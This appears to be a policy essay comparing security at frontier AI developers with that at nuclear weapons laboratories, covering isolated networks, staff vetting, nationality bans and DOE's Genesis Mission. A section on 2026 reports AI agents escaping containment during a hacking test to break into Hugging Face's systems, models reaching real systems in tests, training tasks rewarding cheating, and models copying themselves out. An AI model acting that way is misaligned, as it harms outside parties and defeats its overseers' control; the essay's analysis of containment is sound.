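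AI secrets usually lose their value faster than nuclear ones. Iraq's weapons programme found documents from the 1940s useful decades later, but some AI insights give an advantage for only weeks before another team discovers them or finds something better. Model weights also become outdated quickly. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cited a tracker showing a median of 49 days between a leading developer's frontier releases so far in 2026. Hamre's argument for running faster than rivals therefore fits AI better than bomb design. But a stolen model doesn't become less capable when a newer one appears. If it can break into a hospital's computers today, it can still do so next year unless the hospital has fixed its software.

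More people need to know how a frontier model works than need to read its weights. RAND noted that researchers trying to improve a model and engineers trying to make it run efficiently both need the details of its architecture, the structure that developers choose before training. Operations staff also need to know many techniques. Weapons designers share secrets too, but under need-to-know rules that have been part of their job for decades. Many AI companies have a culture of sharing knowledge openly, so their staff would have to adjust more.

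AI developers also take in more from outside than weapons laboratories do. Weapons scientists read published research, but an AI developer trains its product directly on outside text, code and images. It also relies on a lot of software, some of it written by strangers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* puts the codebases of leading developers at up to billions of lines. Developers usually sell access to their models over the internet, and in 2024 SecurityWeek quoted RAND's judgement that it was not yet feasible to protect such models from the most capable attackers.

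### Isolated networks

RAND grades AI security from level 1, which should stop amateurs, to level 5, which could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable governments. Current best practice falls short of level 5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), sets out how a company might reach it. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the work, though neither company has to follow it.

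Under the draft, a company would train its models and do its research on a network with no connection to the outside world. Hackers abroad couldn't reach it directly, and it would be hard to get stolen files out. Employees could use the network only from shielded, windowless rooms without wireless devices, so they couldn't work from home.

The isolated network would slow researchers most when they needed something from outside. Researchers who can now download a dataset or software in minutes would first have to send it to a staging area. Automated systems would search it for hidden attacks, such as examples planted to make a model misbehave, and people would review what the systems flagged. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no existing method reliably detects such attacks by sophisticated attackers. These measures would therefore protect much less against poisoned data than against hackers.

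Isolation could also limit how companies use their data centres. A company that trains one model at several sites has to keep exchanging updates between them. The draft would cap the rate at which data can leave the area that holds the weights and require staff to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. It offers a speculative suggestion that sites exchange updates once a day, but says that training across several sites may not be feasible.

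### Restricted access to weights

Within the isolated network, the most sensitive weights would sit in more closely guarded enclaves. Only code that the company had tested and cryptographically signed could run there, and two people would have to approve important operations on the weights. If these controls failed, the cap on outgoing data would still slow a theft, because the weights are so large. At 100 kilobytes a second, for example, a thief would need about 230 days to send out 2 terabytes.

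Developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' laptops, according to *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights. Moving the weights to central servers would remove an obvious weakness and might slow development only a little.

The ban on interactive coding in the enclaves would slow development more. Researchers often investigate a fault by running a few lines of code, looking at the result and trying something else. In an enclave they would have to submit each new piece of code for testing and signing. This would slow some safety research in particular, because people who study a model's internal workings need direct access to its weights.

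Thiergart and colleagues would reduce the slowdown through a form of graded protection, letting researchers run unreviewed code elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined machines with limited privileges.

### Divided teams

Securing the weights does little to protect insights, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also divide researchers into compartments that share as little as possible. They illustrate this with an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has found a way to train models with much less computing power, and she needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data.

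| Security level | How Dr Chen gets an answer | What a hacker could get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She reads the full recipe in the other team's files | With her account, every team's insights |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | With her account, her own team's material and the summary |
| 3 | A member of the other team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer | With control of her team's systems, the same, but requests to several teams would raise an alarm |
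| 4 | Two people approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden mark | With control of her team's servers, nothing that would unlock the other team's files |
| 5 | An administrator forwards the request, two people write the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff hand it over on a drive | With control of her team's whole network, nothing on the other team's |

At level 5, Dr Chen doesn't even know who works on the recipe. If the summary doesn't answer her question, she has to repeat the process. She also can't see the full recipe, so she can't notice things in it that neither team thought to ask about. Need-to-know rules can cause the same losses between cleared weapons scientists, but these losses may matter more in AI because researchers often have to combine ideas about data, architecture and training.

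The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether such measures were worthwhile. Most on each side accepted that security was necessary and that it would be disruptive. They differed over whether a particular company's insights were valuable enough to justify the disruption. None of them gave a figure for the productivity lost.

At level 5, staff could also face strict limits on travel and perhaps live at the workplace. At level 4, they would already have to report personal relationships and let the company review their publications. An AI researcher who found these rules intolerable could take a job with a competitor without them. Weapons designers have fewer other employers to choose from, so they are more likely to put up with restrictions that would drive AI researchers away.

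### Clearing the staff

People with access can still leak information from isolated networks and compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts worried most about human sources, including employees who let something slip in conversation. The SL5 draft would sort employees into five tiers, with more thorough vetting and monitoring at each higher tier. Vetting could catch some people whom a foreign government had recruited or planted. Only top-tier employees could enter the shielded rooms without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present. Every terminal on the isolated network would be in such a room, so most researchers would need to be in the top tier or have a constant escort.

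The main day-to-day burden would be waiting to start work, and this could matter more in AI than at a weapons laboratory. Suppose, for example, that the length of task an AI model can complete doubles every four months. A recruit who waits 12 months for a clearance, which is plausible given past experience at the weapons laboratories, would miss three doublings. If the best models could handle two-hour tasks when she accepted the job, they could handle 16-hour tasks when she started. At one release every 49 days, her employer would have released about seven models while she waited.

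Her skills could still be worth more than an eighth as much, because she could do less sensitive work while she waited and much of what she knew about mathematics or programming would still apply. But the project that needed her would probably be over by the time she could join. By contrast, a warhead designer who arrives a year late can still do most of the job, because a warhead programme lasts for years.

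### When security pays for itself in lead time

A simple formula can express Hamre's argument about running faster and slowing rivals. Suppose security slows a developer's work by a share *s* for *T* months, so the developer loses *sT* months of progress. Suppose also that a theft would erase a lead of *L* months, and that security cuts the chance of a theft by *d*. On average, security then saves *dL* months of lead. It saves more lead than it loses if *dL* is greater than *sT*, or equivalently if *d* is greater than *sT/L*.

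Suppose security rules slow development by 10 per cent for 12 months, and the lead is four months. The rules use up 1.2 months, or 30 per cent of the lead, so they must cut the chance of theft by more than 30 percentage points to save more lead than they use up, for example from 50 per cent to below 20. If the chance of theft was only 25 per cent without the rules, even perfect security would use up more lead than it saved.

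The result depends heavily on the assumptions. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a policy paper on frontier AI, puts China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the American frontier. The table shows how a lead of that size would change the result over 12 months.

| Slowdown from security | Cut in theft risk needed with a 4-month lead | Cut needed with a 7.5-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 points | 8 points |
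| 10% | 30 points | 16 points |
| 25% | 75 points | 40 points |

The formula's most serious omission is the harm that someone could do with a stolen model. A criminal gang could use one that was good at hacking without competing to develop AI, and the developer could no longer monitor its use or block dangerous requests. To include this harm, policymakers would have to decide how many months of lead they would give up to avoid it. If they chose eight months, the total loss from a theft in the first illustration would be 12 months instead of four, and security would need to cut the risk by only 10 percentage points.

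The company may not count that harm, because much of it would fall on other people. Nevo gives this as one reason companies spend too little on security. Another is that a developer that tightens security when its American competitors do not may fall behind them, even if the United States keeps its lead over China. The formula treats the developer and the country as if they had the same interests.

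The formula also assumes that a theft erases the whole lead. A rival that copied the weights would have the current model but not necessarily the skill to build the next one, so part of the lead might survive. A rival that stole insights might keep benefiting for years. The formula also ignores sabotage, such as a foreign government planting a hidden flaw in a model and exploiting it during a war.

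Nobody has a good estimate of *s*, and its value would differ between rules. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that security at levels 1 and 2 imposes little burden and that serious disruption comes at levels 4 and 5. A developer could therefore take many precautions that impose little burden, even if the formula ruled out the strictest ones.

Another option is to postpone the burdensome rules. Nevo wants the government and industry to develop strong security tools now without necessarily using them yet. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. If a 10 per cent slowdown lasted only three months, the rules would have to cut the risk of theft by 7.5 percentage points, instead of 30, to protect a four-month lead. But a thief could strike before the switch, and companies would have to start work on buildings and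 secure chips years in advance.

Nevo also proposes highly secure data centres that the government would own and run through partnerships like those at the DOE laboratories. He expects them to cost tens of billions of dollars. Public money would spare companies some of the expense, but the arrangement could bring the oversight burden that the 2015 laboratory commission described.

### What security cost AI developers in 2026

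In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing or stopping some of their work to improve security. Their reports cover protection against theft, which stops people from copying a model, and containment, which stops the model itself from reaching systems it has no permission to use. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* makes a similar distinction, listing model theft under security and harm that models cause on their own under alignment.

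In July, OpenAI failed to contain its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) during a test of hacking skills, and they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and checked each kind of work before resuming it. It also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

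A second pause concerned Astra, a model OpenAI was still developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements.

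On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of these workloads were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure in dollars or months. Monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it checked. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, but the company was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

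Containment probably caused most of this delay. The new requirements for Astra included stronger encryption and protection of its weights, which guard against theft. They also included isolated test environments, limits on its use of tools and monitoring of its reasoning, which mainly restrain the model. OpenAI didn't say which requirements had delayed which work. The two-week pause is about 4 per cent of a year, but that would be the wrong value for *s* in the formula, because the pause affected only some training and followed an attack by OpenAI's own agents.

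Anthropic's experience is better evidence on theft. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company began strengthening its defences in early April, months before it learned of any incident, partly because its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

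If all 150 engineers were away for three months, the transfer used about 37 person-years of work. The true figure could be higher or lower, since Anthropic didn't say how long each engineer was away. The total also includes work on reliability and privacy, and leaves out the researchers. The push included reducing the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default. Blocking this traffic also helps with containment, because it makes it harder for a model to reach the internet as well as for a thief to send out a file.

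Anthropic's later pauses had little to do with theft. A freeze of about a month, starting in April, was meant to fix training tasks that rewarded cheating. In July, Anthropic discovered that its models had gained access to real computer systems during tests, because someone had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. It then stopped some hacking tests and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning.

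Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat, so they expect many of the same defences to work against both spies and models. But background checks on employees don't restrain a model, and software that monitors a model's reasoning won't detect an engineer photographing a screen. Citing the pauses of 2026 as proof that secrecy slows AI research is much the same mistake as citing the 2015 commission as proof that secrecy drives away scientists.

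### If AI does more of the research

The argument that strict security drives away talent would be much weaker if AI could do the researchers' work. A company could run thousands of copies of a model inside an isolated network, with a small group of thoroughly vetted people to direct them. Only those people would need clearances or might resign because the company reads their messages.

Developers say they are moving in this direction. According to Nevo, Google and Microsoft both claimed in 2025 that AI wrote as much as 30 per cent of their code, and one Anthropic developer gave a much higher figure for some projects. Current shares at Google and Microsoft may be quite different. Thiergart and colleagues report that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. They also quote the head of Anthropic as suggesting that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor on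 its own.

These figures are weak evidence about AI's role in research. The companies measure the shares themselves, and high shares help them sell their AI tools. The shares also cover only code, and AI may write the routine parts while people choose the experiments and interpret the results. The companies that made the forecasts benefit if investors believe them.

Anthropic's account suggests that people were still a bottleneck in 2026. The company had automated the review of its training tasks, but people had to judge the flagged tasks. They couldn't keep up, and sometimes dismissed warnings that turned out to be correct. Anthropic also had to take 150 engineers off its products to improve security, which it wouldn't have needed to do if AI could have done all of the security work.

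Even if automation made it easier to manage with fewer researchers, it would make delays matter more. Suppose a team spends nine days preparing an experiment and one day waiting for security approval, so approval takes up a tenth of the total time. If AI cuts the preparation to one day and people still need a day to approve the experiment, approval takes up half. Any rule that requires a person to sign code, check data or escort a visitor would also take up a larger share of the time. And each remaining researcher might direct hundreds of AI agents, so losing a researcher to a slow clearance could hold up far more work than it does now.

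Developers could automate some of the checks too. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon. But a model that checks other models could have hidden faults, and AI assistants create new ways for secrets to leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to every team's files might reveal one team's insights to another, which would undo the separation between compartments.

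A theft would also do more damage if the model could do AI research. At present, a thief who copies a model's weights lacks much of the developer's knowledge of how to build the next one. With enough chips, the thief could use such a model to find that knowledge. The developer would have a larger lead to lose, which would justify a greater slowdown. Thiergart and colleagues therefore treat a company close to automating its research as a main case for level 5 security. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the present course, companies will probably reach that point before level 5 is ready.

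## Who may build AI models, and under what vetting

As long as AI research needs people, someone has to decide who may work on the most capable models. Current proposals range from leaving the decision to AI companies to moving the work into government facilities with cleared staff. Others would vet employees according to the harm they could do, or exclude foreign nationals. Each proposal has a rough equivalent at the DOE laboratories, but several rich employers compete for AI researchers, which has been true of few weapons designers.

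### How many researchers come from abroad

AI companies don't publish figures on their researchers' nationality. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, found that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 Just Security article by Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute, cites this estimate. Its broad definition includes naturalised citizens and could include US-born researchers with foreign degrees.

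MacroPolo's *US AI research landscape* puts the foreign-born share of researchers at top US institutions above 65 per cent in 2024, up from about 40 per cent in 2010. MacroPolo often classifies researchers by where they studied, so its figure may not accurately reflect birthplace.

In June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg named 11 researchers who were joining Meta's new Superintelligence Lab. All were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025). *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (IFP, 2025) found that 25 of the 42 American companies on a Forbes list of top AI start-ups had at least one immigrant founder, though this doesn't show who does the companies' research.

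None of these figures shows how many researchers are still foreign nationals, the group a ban would affect. A ban on Chinese nationals could have kept out as many as seven of Meta's 11 recruits, or none if all seven had become US citizens.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that the United States was still good at keeping the top Chinese-origin AI researchers it already had. It also saw signs in limited data that talented researchers were increasingly staying in China instead of coming to America. New restrictions could therefore do more harm by discouraging people from coming than by making current staff leave.

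### Leaving it to the companies

AI companies mostly decide whom to hire and what each employee may see. The best argument for this is that a company knows which of its secrets matter, loses money if they leak, and can change its rules much faster than DOE can revise an order. In 2025, for example, OpenAI installed fingerprint scanners, cut the number of employees who could see sensitive projects, and blocked unapproved connections to the internet. Wilkins relayed these details from the Financial Times in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*.

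Companies are worse at judging whom to trust. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial background checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment, not debts that a foreign government could exploit or contacts with its intelligence services. Even basic identity checks can fail. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get American IT jobs.

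Two recent cases involved employees of leading companies. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In early October authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. If the allegation is true, he did this after OpenAI had tightened its security, and it isn't clear that a deeper background check would have stopped him.

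Companies could vet employees more thoroughly without the government's help. The SL5 draft, for example, sorts employees into five tiers, and a company would interview those in the top two and check their references. Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest a private company can feasibly get to a security clearance. But they leave open whether it would be enough against the most capable governments, and think companies may need their own government's legal powers or information.

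The 2015 laboratory commission argued that contractors should choose their own methods, which supports leaving screening to AI companies. The Rudman panel's long list of ignored warnings is evidence against doing so. But DOE has more power over a laboratory than the government has over an AI company, because DOE owns the laboratory's secrets and can fine the contractor for failing to protect them, whereas an AI company owns its own secrets.

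### Vetting according to risk

In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to form security partnerships with willing AI companies. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence and "assisting with personnel vetting".

Khawam and Schnabel explained how companies could use this help. Their proposal starts from the deemed export rule, which covers showing controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States. An AI company can break this rule even if no one opens a restricted file, because a model may generate controlled information in an answer.

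The Law Reform Institute tested this risk with an expert on arms export rules, using public models from four leading American developers. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one category of military technology. The testers asked straightforward questions and didn't try to get around the models' safeguards. They didn't build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the test shows a legal risk more clearly than a practical one.

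The proposal has four main steps:

1. The company writes a technology control plan, which is a set of procedures that defence contractors, universities and national laboratories already use for restricted technology. It covers physical and computer security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. An AI company would also log what employees ask its internal models and what the models answer.

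2. The company sorts jobs by how much harm the employee could do, and vets people in the riskier jobs more thoroughly.

3. Government agencies help with the checks that need intelligence. They could keep the sensitive evidence and send the company only a recommendation about access.

4. If a foreign employee's job involves controlled technology and no exception applies, the company seeks an export licence for that person. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until the licence arrives.

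The second step would work roughly as follows.

| What the employee can do | What the company checks |
|---|---|
| Most jobs | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people |
| Query unreleased models, or test models for chemical, biological, nuclear or hacking risks | Contacts with countries that raise concern |
| Move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards | Foreign ties and financial weaknesses, using a detailed questionnaire, adapted clearance guidelines and continuous vetting |

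For the middle group, Khawam and Schnabel borrow a test from the arms export rules. It covers regular travel to certain countries, business ties there, and continuing contact with their agents or nationals. It is meant to judge people by their conduct instead of their nationality. But a researcher who phones her parents in Shanghai every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. Unless the examiners judge which contacts matter, the test will flag almost every Chinese researcher and work much like a test of nationality.

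Chinese nationals would face more limits anyway. Some licence exceptions cover citizens of partner countries, but none covers China, and the government's policy is to refuse Chinese nationals access to military technical data. Khawam and Schnabel expect that companies would have to keep Chinese nationals out of some tests designed to draw weapons information from a model. They could still do most other work.

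The proposal is weakest on fairness. It includes no appeal for an employee who loses access, and it doesn't explain how companies would comply with the federal ban on discrimination by national origin. It would also weaken protections in California, where an employer that uses an outside firm's investigative report must tell the employee about the inquiry, get written permission and let the employee request a copy. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress could override these requirements for certain sensitive AI jobs, because the requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence.

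An AI researcher might lose a job because of a secret recommendation that he could neither read nor challenge. A DOE employee has more protection, because doubtful clearance cases go to a formal review. The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, also require government vetters to avoid unlawful discrimination. As a condition of overriding the state rules, Congress could require that researchers be able to appeal to officials who can see the evidence.

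Vetting based only on export law would also miss permanent residents, because the export rules don't count them as foreign persons. It would therefore have skipped the engineer whom prosecutors accuse of bugging OpenAI. Vetting everyone in a sensitive job, whatever their nationality, would include permanent residents and be easier to defend as fair.

### What DOE's experience suggests about graded vetting

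DOE already grades its checks on foreign researchers in a similar way, and its experience shows how the approach could fail. When laboratory staff couldn't tell which technologies were sensitive, they cut back their work with foreigners to be safe. AI companies may find it even harder to tell, because nobody can be sure in advance what a model will output. Without clear government guidance, cautious company lawyers may treat every foreign employee as a high risk.

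The other danger is that too many jobs end up in the strictest group. Khawam and Schnabel expect only a few employees to need the deepest vetting. But under the SL5 draft, which also has graded tiers, most researchers might need it just to enter the rooms where they work, and the scheme would then affect them much as a blanket rule would.

The government may also lack the staff to help. In May 2025 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the department had not requested enough employees to review researchers' disclosures and oversee more than 27,000 academic research awards. Officials later looked to automated vetting, according to Navy Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026). AI companies have far fewer people in sensitive jobs, but those people need more thorough checks than a search for undisclosed funding.

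The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities, but didn't put them in the top ten for importance. They evidently considered the checks useful and fairly cheap, but not the main defence.

### Excluding people by nationality

Officials in the Trump administration have discussed barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models. Khawam and Schnabel, citing The Information, report that industry objections kept the idea out of a June 2026 executive order. The idea resembles the ban that Republican senators want at the DOE laboratories. The senators' bill exempts permanent residents, but it is unclear from the reports how the administration's idea would treat them.

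The senators' point that vetting can't predict who will come under pressure later is stronger for an AI company. An employee with access to model weights might steal years of work in minutes, so a single vetting mistake could be enough to lose that work. Exclusion would also be simpler than vetting, because a company would only need to check a person's citizenship.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The government lifted the order on 30 June. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive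 Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) calls the episode a nineteen-day shutdown.

The episode doesn't show how much a permanent rule would reduce research. It was short, Anthropic had no time to prepare, and most of those who lost access were customers. With several months' notice, it could have given foreign employees other work or applied for licences. Companies could also have learned which projects depended on those employees, but nobody has published figures on this.

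Outside reviewers have judged the weapons laboratories' research to be good, even though the laboratories reserve almost all their classified work for US citizens. This gives some support for excluding foreign nationals. But Los Alamos found that citizen applicants can be scarce in narrow fields. If CSET's figure is even roughly right for AI companies, banning all foreign nationals could remove a large part of their research staff.

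An excluded AI researcher may also find similar work elsewhere more easily than an excluded weapons physicist. A physicist who can't work on American warheads can usually do open research instead, but few foreign governments would trust him with their own bombs. An AI researcher who has to leave a company in San Francisco could join one in London or Beijing and do nearly the same job. The ban would stop him from learning new secrets, but he would take his skills and what he already knew to a competitor.

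### The Genesis Mission

DOE is also developing AI itself. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, comparing its ambition to that of the Manhattan Project. Under the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), DOE must build the American Science and Security Platform, which will connect the laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing and federal scientific data. Researchers will use it to train foundation models for particular sciences and create AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. DOE aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, according to McKenzie (2025).

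The order gave DOE 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. DOE had until 21 August 2026 to try to demonstrate a working version of the platform on at least one of them. In June, NSPM-11 directed DOE to use the mission for national security work as well, including through partnerships with companies.

Companies, universities and other outside partners will share the platform, so DOE has to decide who may use what. The order has elements of both graded protection and a blanket rule.

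| Requirement | Which approach it resembles |
|---|---|
| Follow the classification rules that apply to the data | Graded protection |
| Use "risk-based" cybersecurity when adding outside datasets | Graded protection |
| Apply "uniform and stringent" data and cybersecurity rules to non-federal partners | Blanket rule |
| Ensure "the highest standards of vetting" for users and collaborators | Blanket rule |

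"Uniform" in the last requirement could mean that every laboratory follows the same procedure, with stricter checks for more sensitive data. If DOE instead applied the requirement literally, a graduate student who wanted to use a climate model would face the same vetting as an engineer working with weapons data. That would repeat the mistake Hamre's commission criticised, and the order doesn't demand it. LawAI, a research institute, points out that the order doesn't refer to any particular regulations, new or existing. DOE therefore has a lot of freedom, and its August 2026 security order favours protection based on risk.

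The lighter checks on visiting scientists who use X-ray sources and other big facilities are a useful precedent for how DOE could treat users of open scientific models. If Congress passed the GATE Act, however, most nationals of the five countries it covers would need a waiver even to use the platform remotely.

But an X-ray source gives visitors only their own results, while an AI model can draw on everything in its training data. Suppose DOE trains a materials model on 50 datasets, each harmless alone. The model might combine them to answer a question about weapons components that no single dataset could answer. Graded protection has always had trouble with secrets that someone can assemble from harmless pieces, and here a user might get the assembled secret just by asking. DOE would therefore have to test each finished model and restrict it based on what it can reveal, as well as what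 went into it.

Using Genesis for national security makes this problem more likely, because scientists will want to combine open research with sensitive data. Keeping a separate version of a model trained only on open data would reduce the risk. The open version would be less capable in some fields, but more people could use it.

### Government-run development by cleared staff

Some proposals would bring frontier AI under partial government control. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the United States lead a partnership of allied governments and companies to develop it. Countries and companies would have a reason to join because they would need access to advanced chips. Gekker and colleagues see the DOE laboratories as natural places for AI companies to find secure computing and expertise, though they don't propose a government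 takeover.

The case for government involvement is strongest for level 5 security. Gekker and colleagues estimate that companies could reach level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years with private money, but that level 5 would take at least five years and require active help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force has an earlier goal of 2028 or 2029. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security services, and they disclose that the company could profit from their recommendations. But they are right that only the government can run a classified site or check an employee's contacts against its intelligence files.

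Cleared staff at the weapons laboratories have done excellent research for decades under government control, but decisions there can be slow because they pass through layers of federal approval. An AI company that releases a new model every few weeks could lose its lead while waiting for approval.

Requiring clearances would also exclude more people than the senators' ban on five nationalities, because non-citizens cannot get them. A Canadian engineer would normally be ineligible, and so would a permanent resident who had lived in California for 20 years. The same rule could have kept Enrico Fermi out of the Manhattan Project, since he was still an Italian citizen in 1942, when his team started the first nuclear reactor. An allied partnership could partly solve this problem if its members agreed to accept one another's vetting.

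The government would also have to recruit the staff. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) warned that the government had too few AI security experts to respond to a crisis, and that hiring typically takes months. NSPM-11 called for a reserve of outside AI experts to help federal agencies. A reserve might work for emergencies, but building frontier models requires full-time researchers for years.

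Pay would be the hardest problem. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of up to nine figures, according to Wilkins. At $90,000 each, $100 million would have covered a year's salary for about 1,100 of the scientists whom companies were recruiting from the weapons laboratories in 2000. A contractor running a government AI project could pay more than the civil service does, but Congress would probably object to pay on the scale of Meta's offers.

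OpenAI was tightening its security at about the same time as Meta was making these offers, so it is hard to tell from OpenAI's departures whether the new rules drove people away. Researchers who study the weapons laboratories in 2000 face the same difficulty, because money and security changed together there too. A company could impose strict vetting more easily if its American competitors had to do the same. But NSPM-11 covers only willing companies, so a researcher can still avoid government vetting by joining a company that hasn't signed up.
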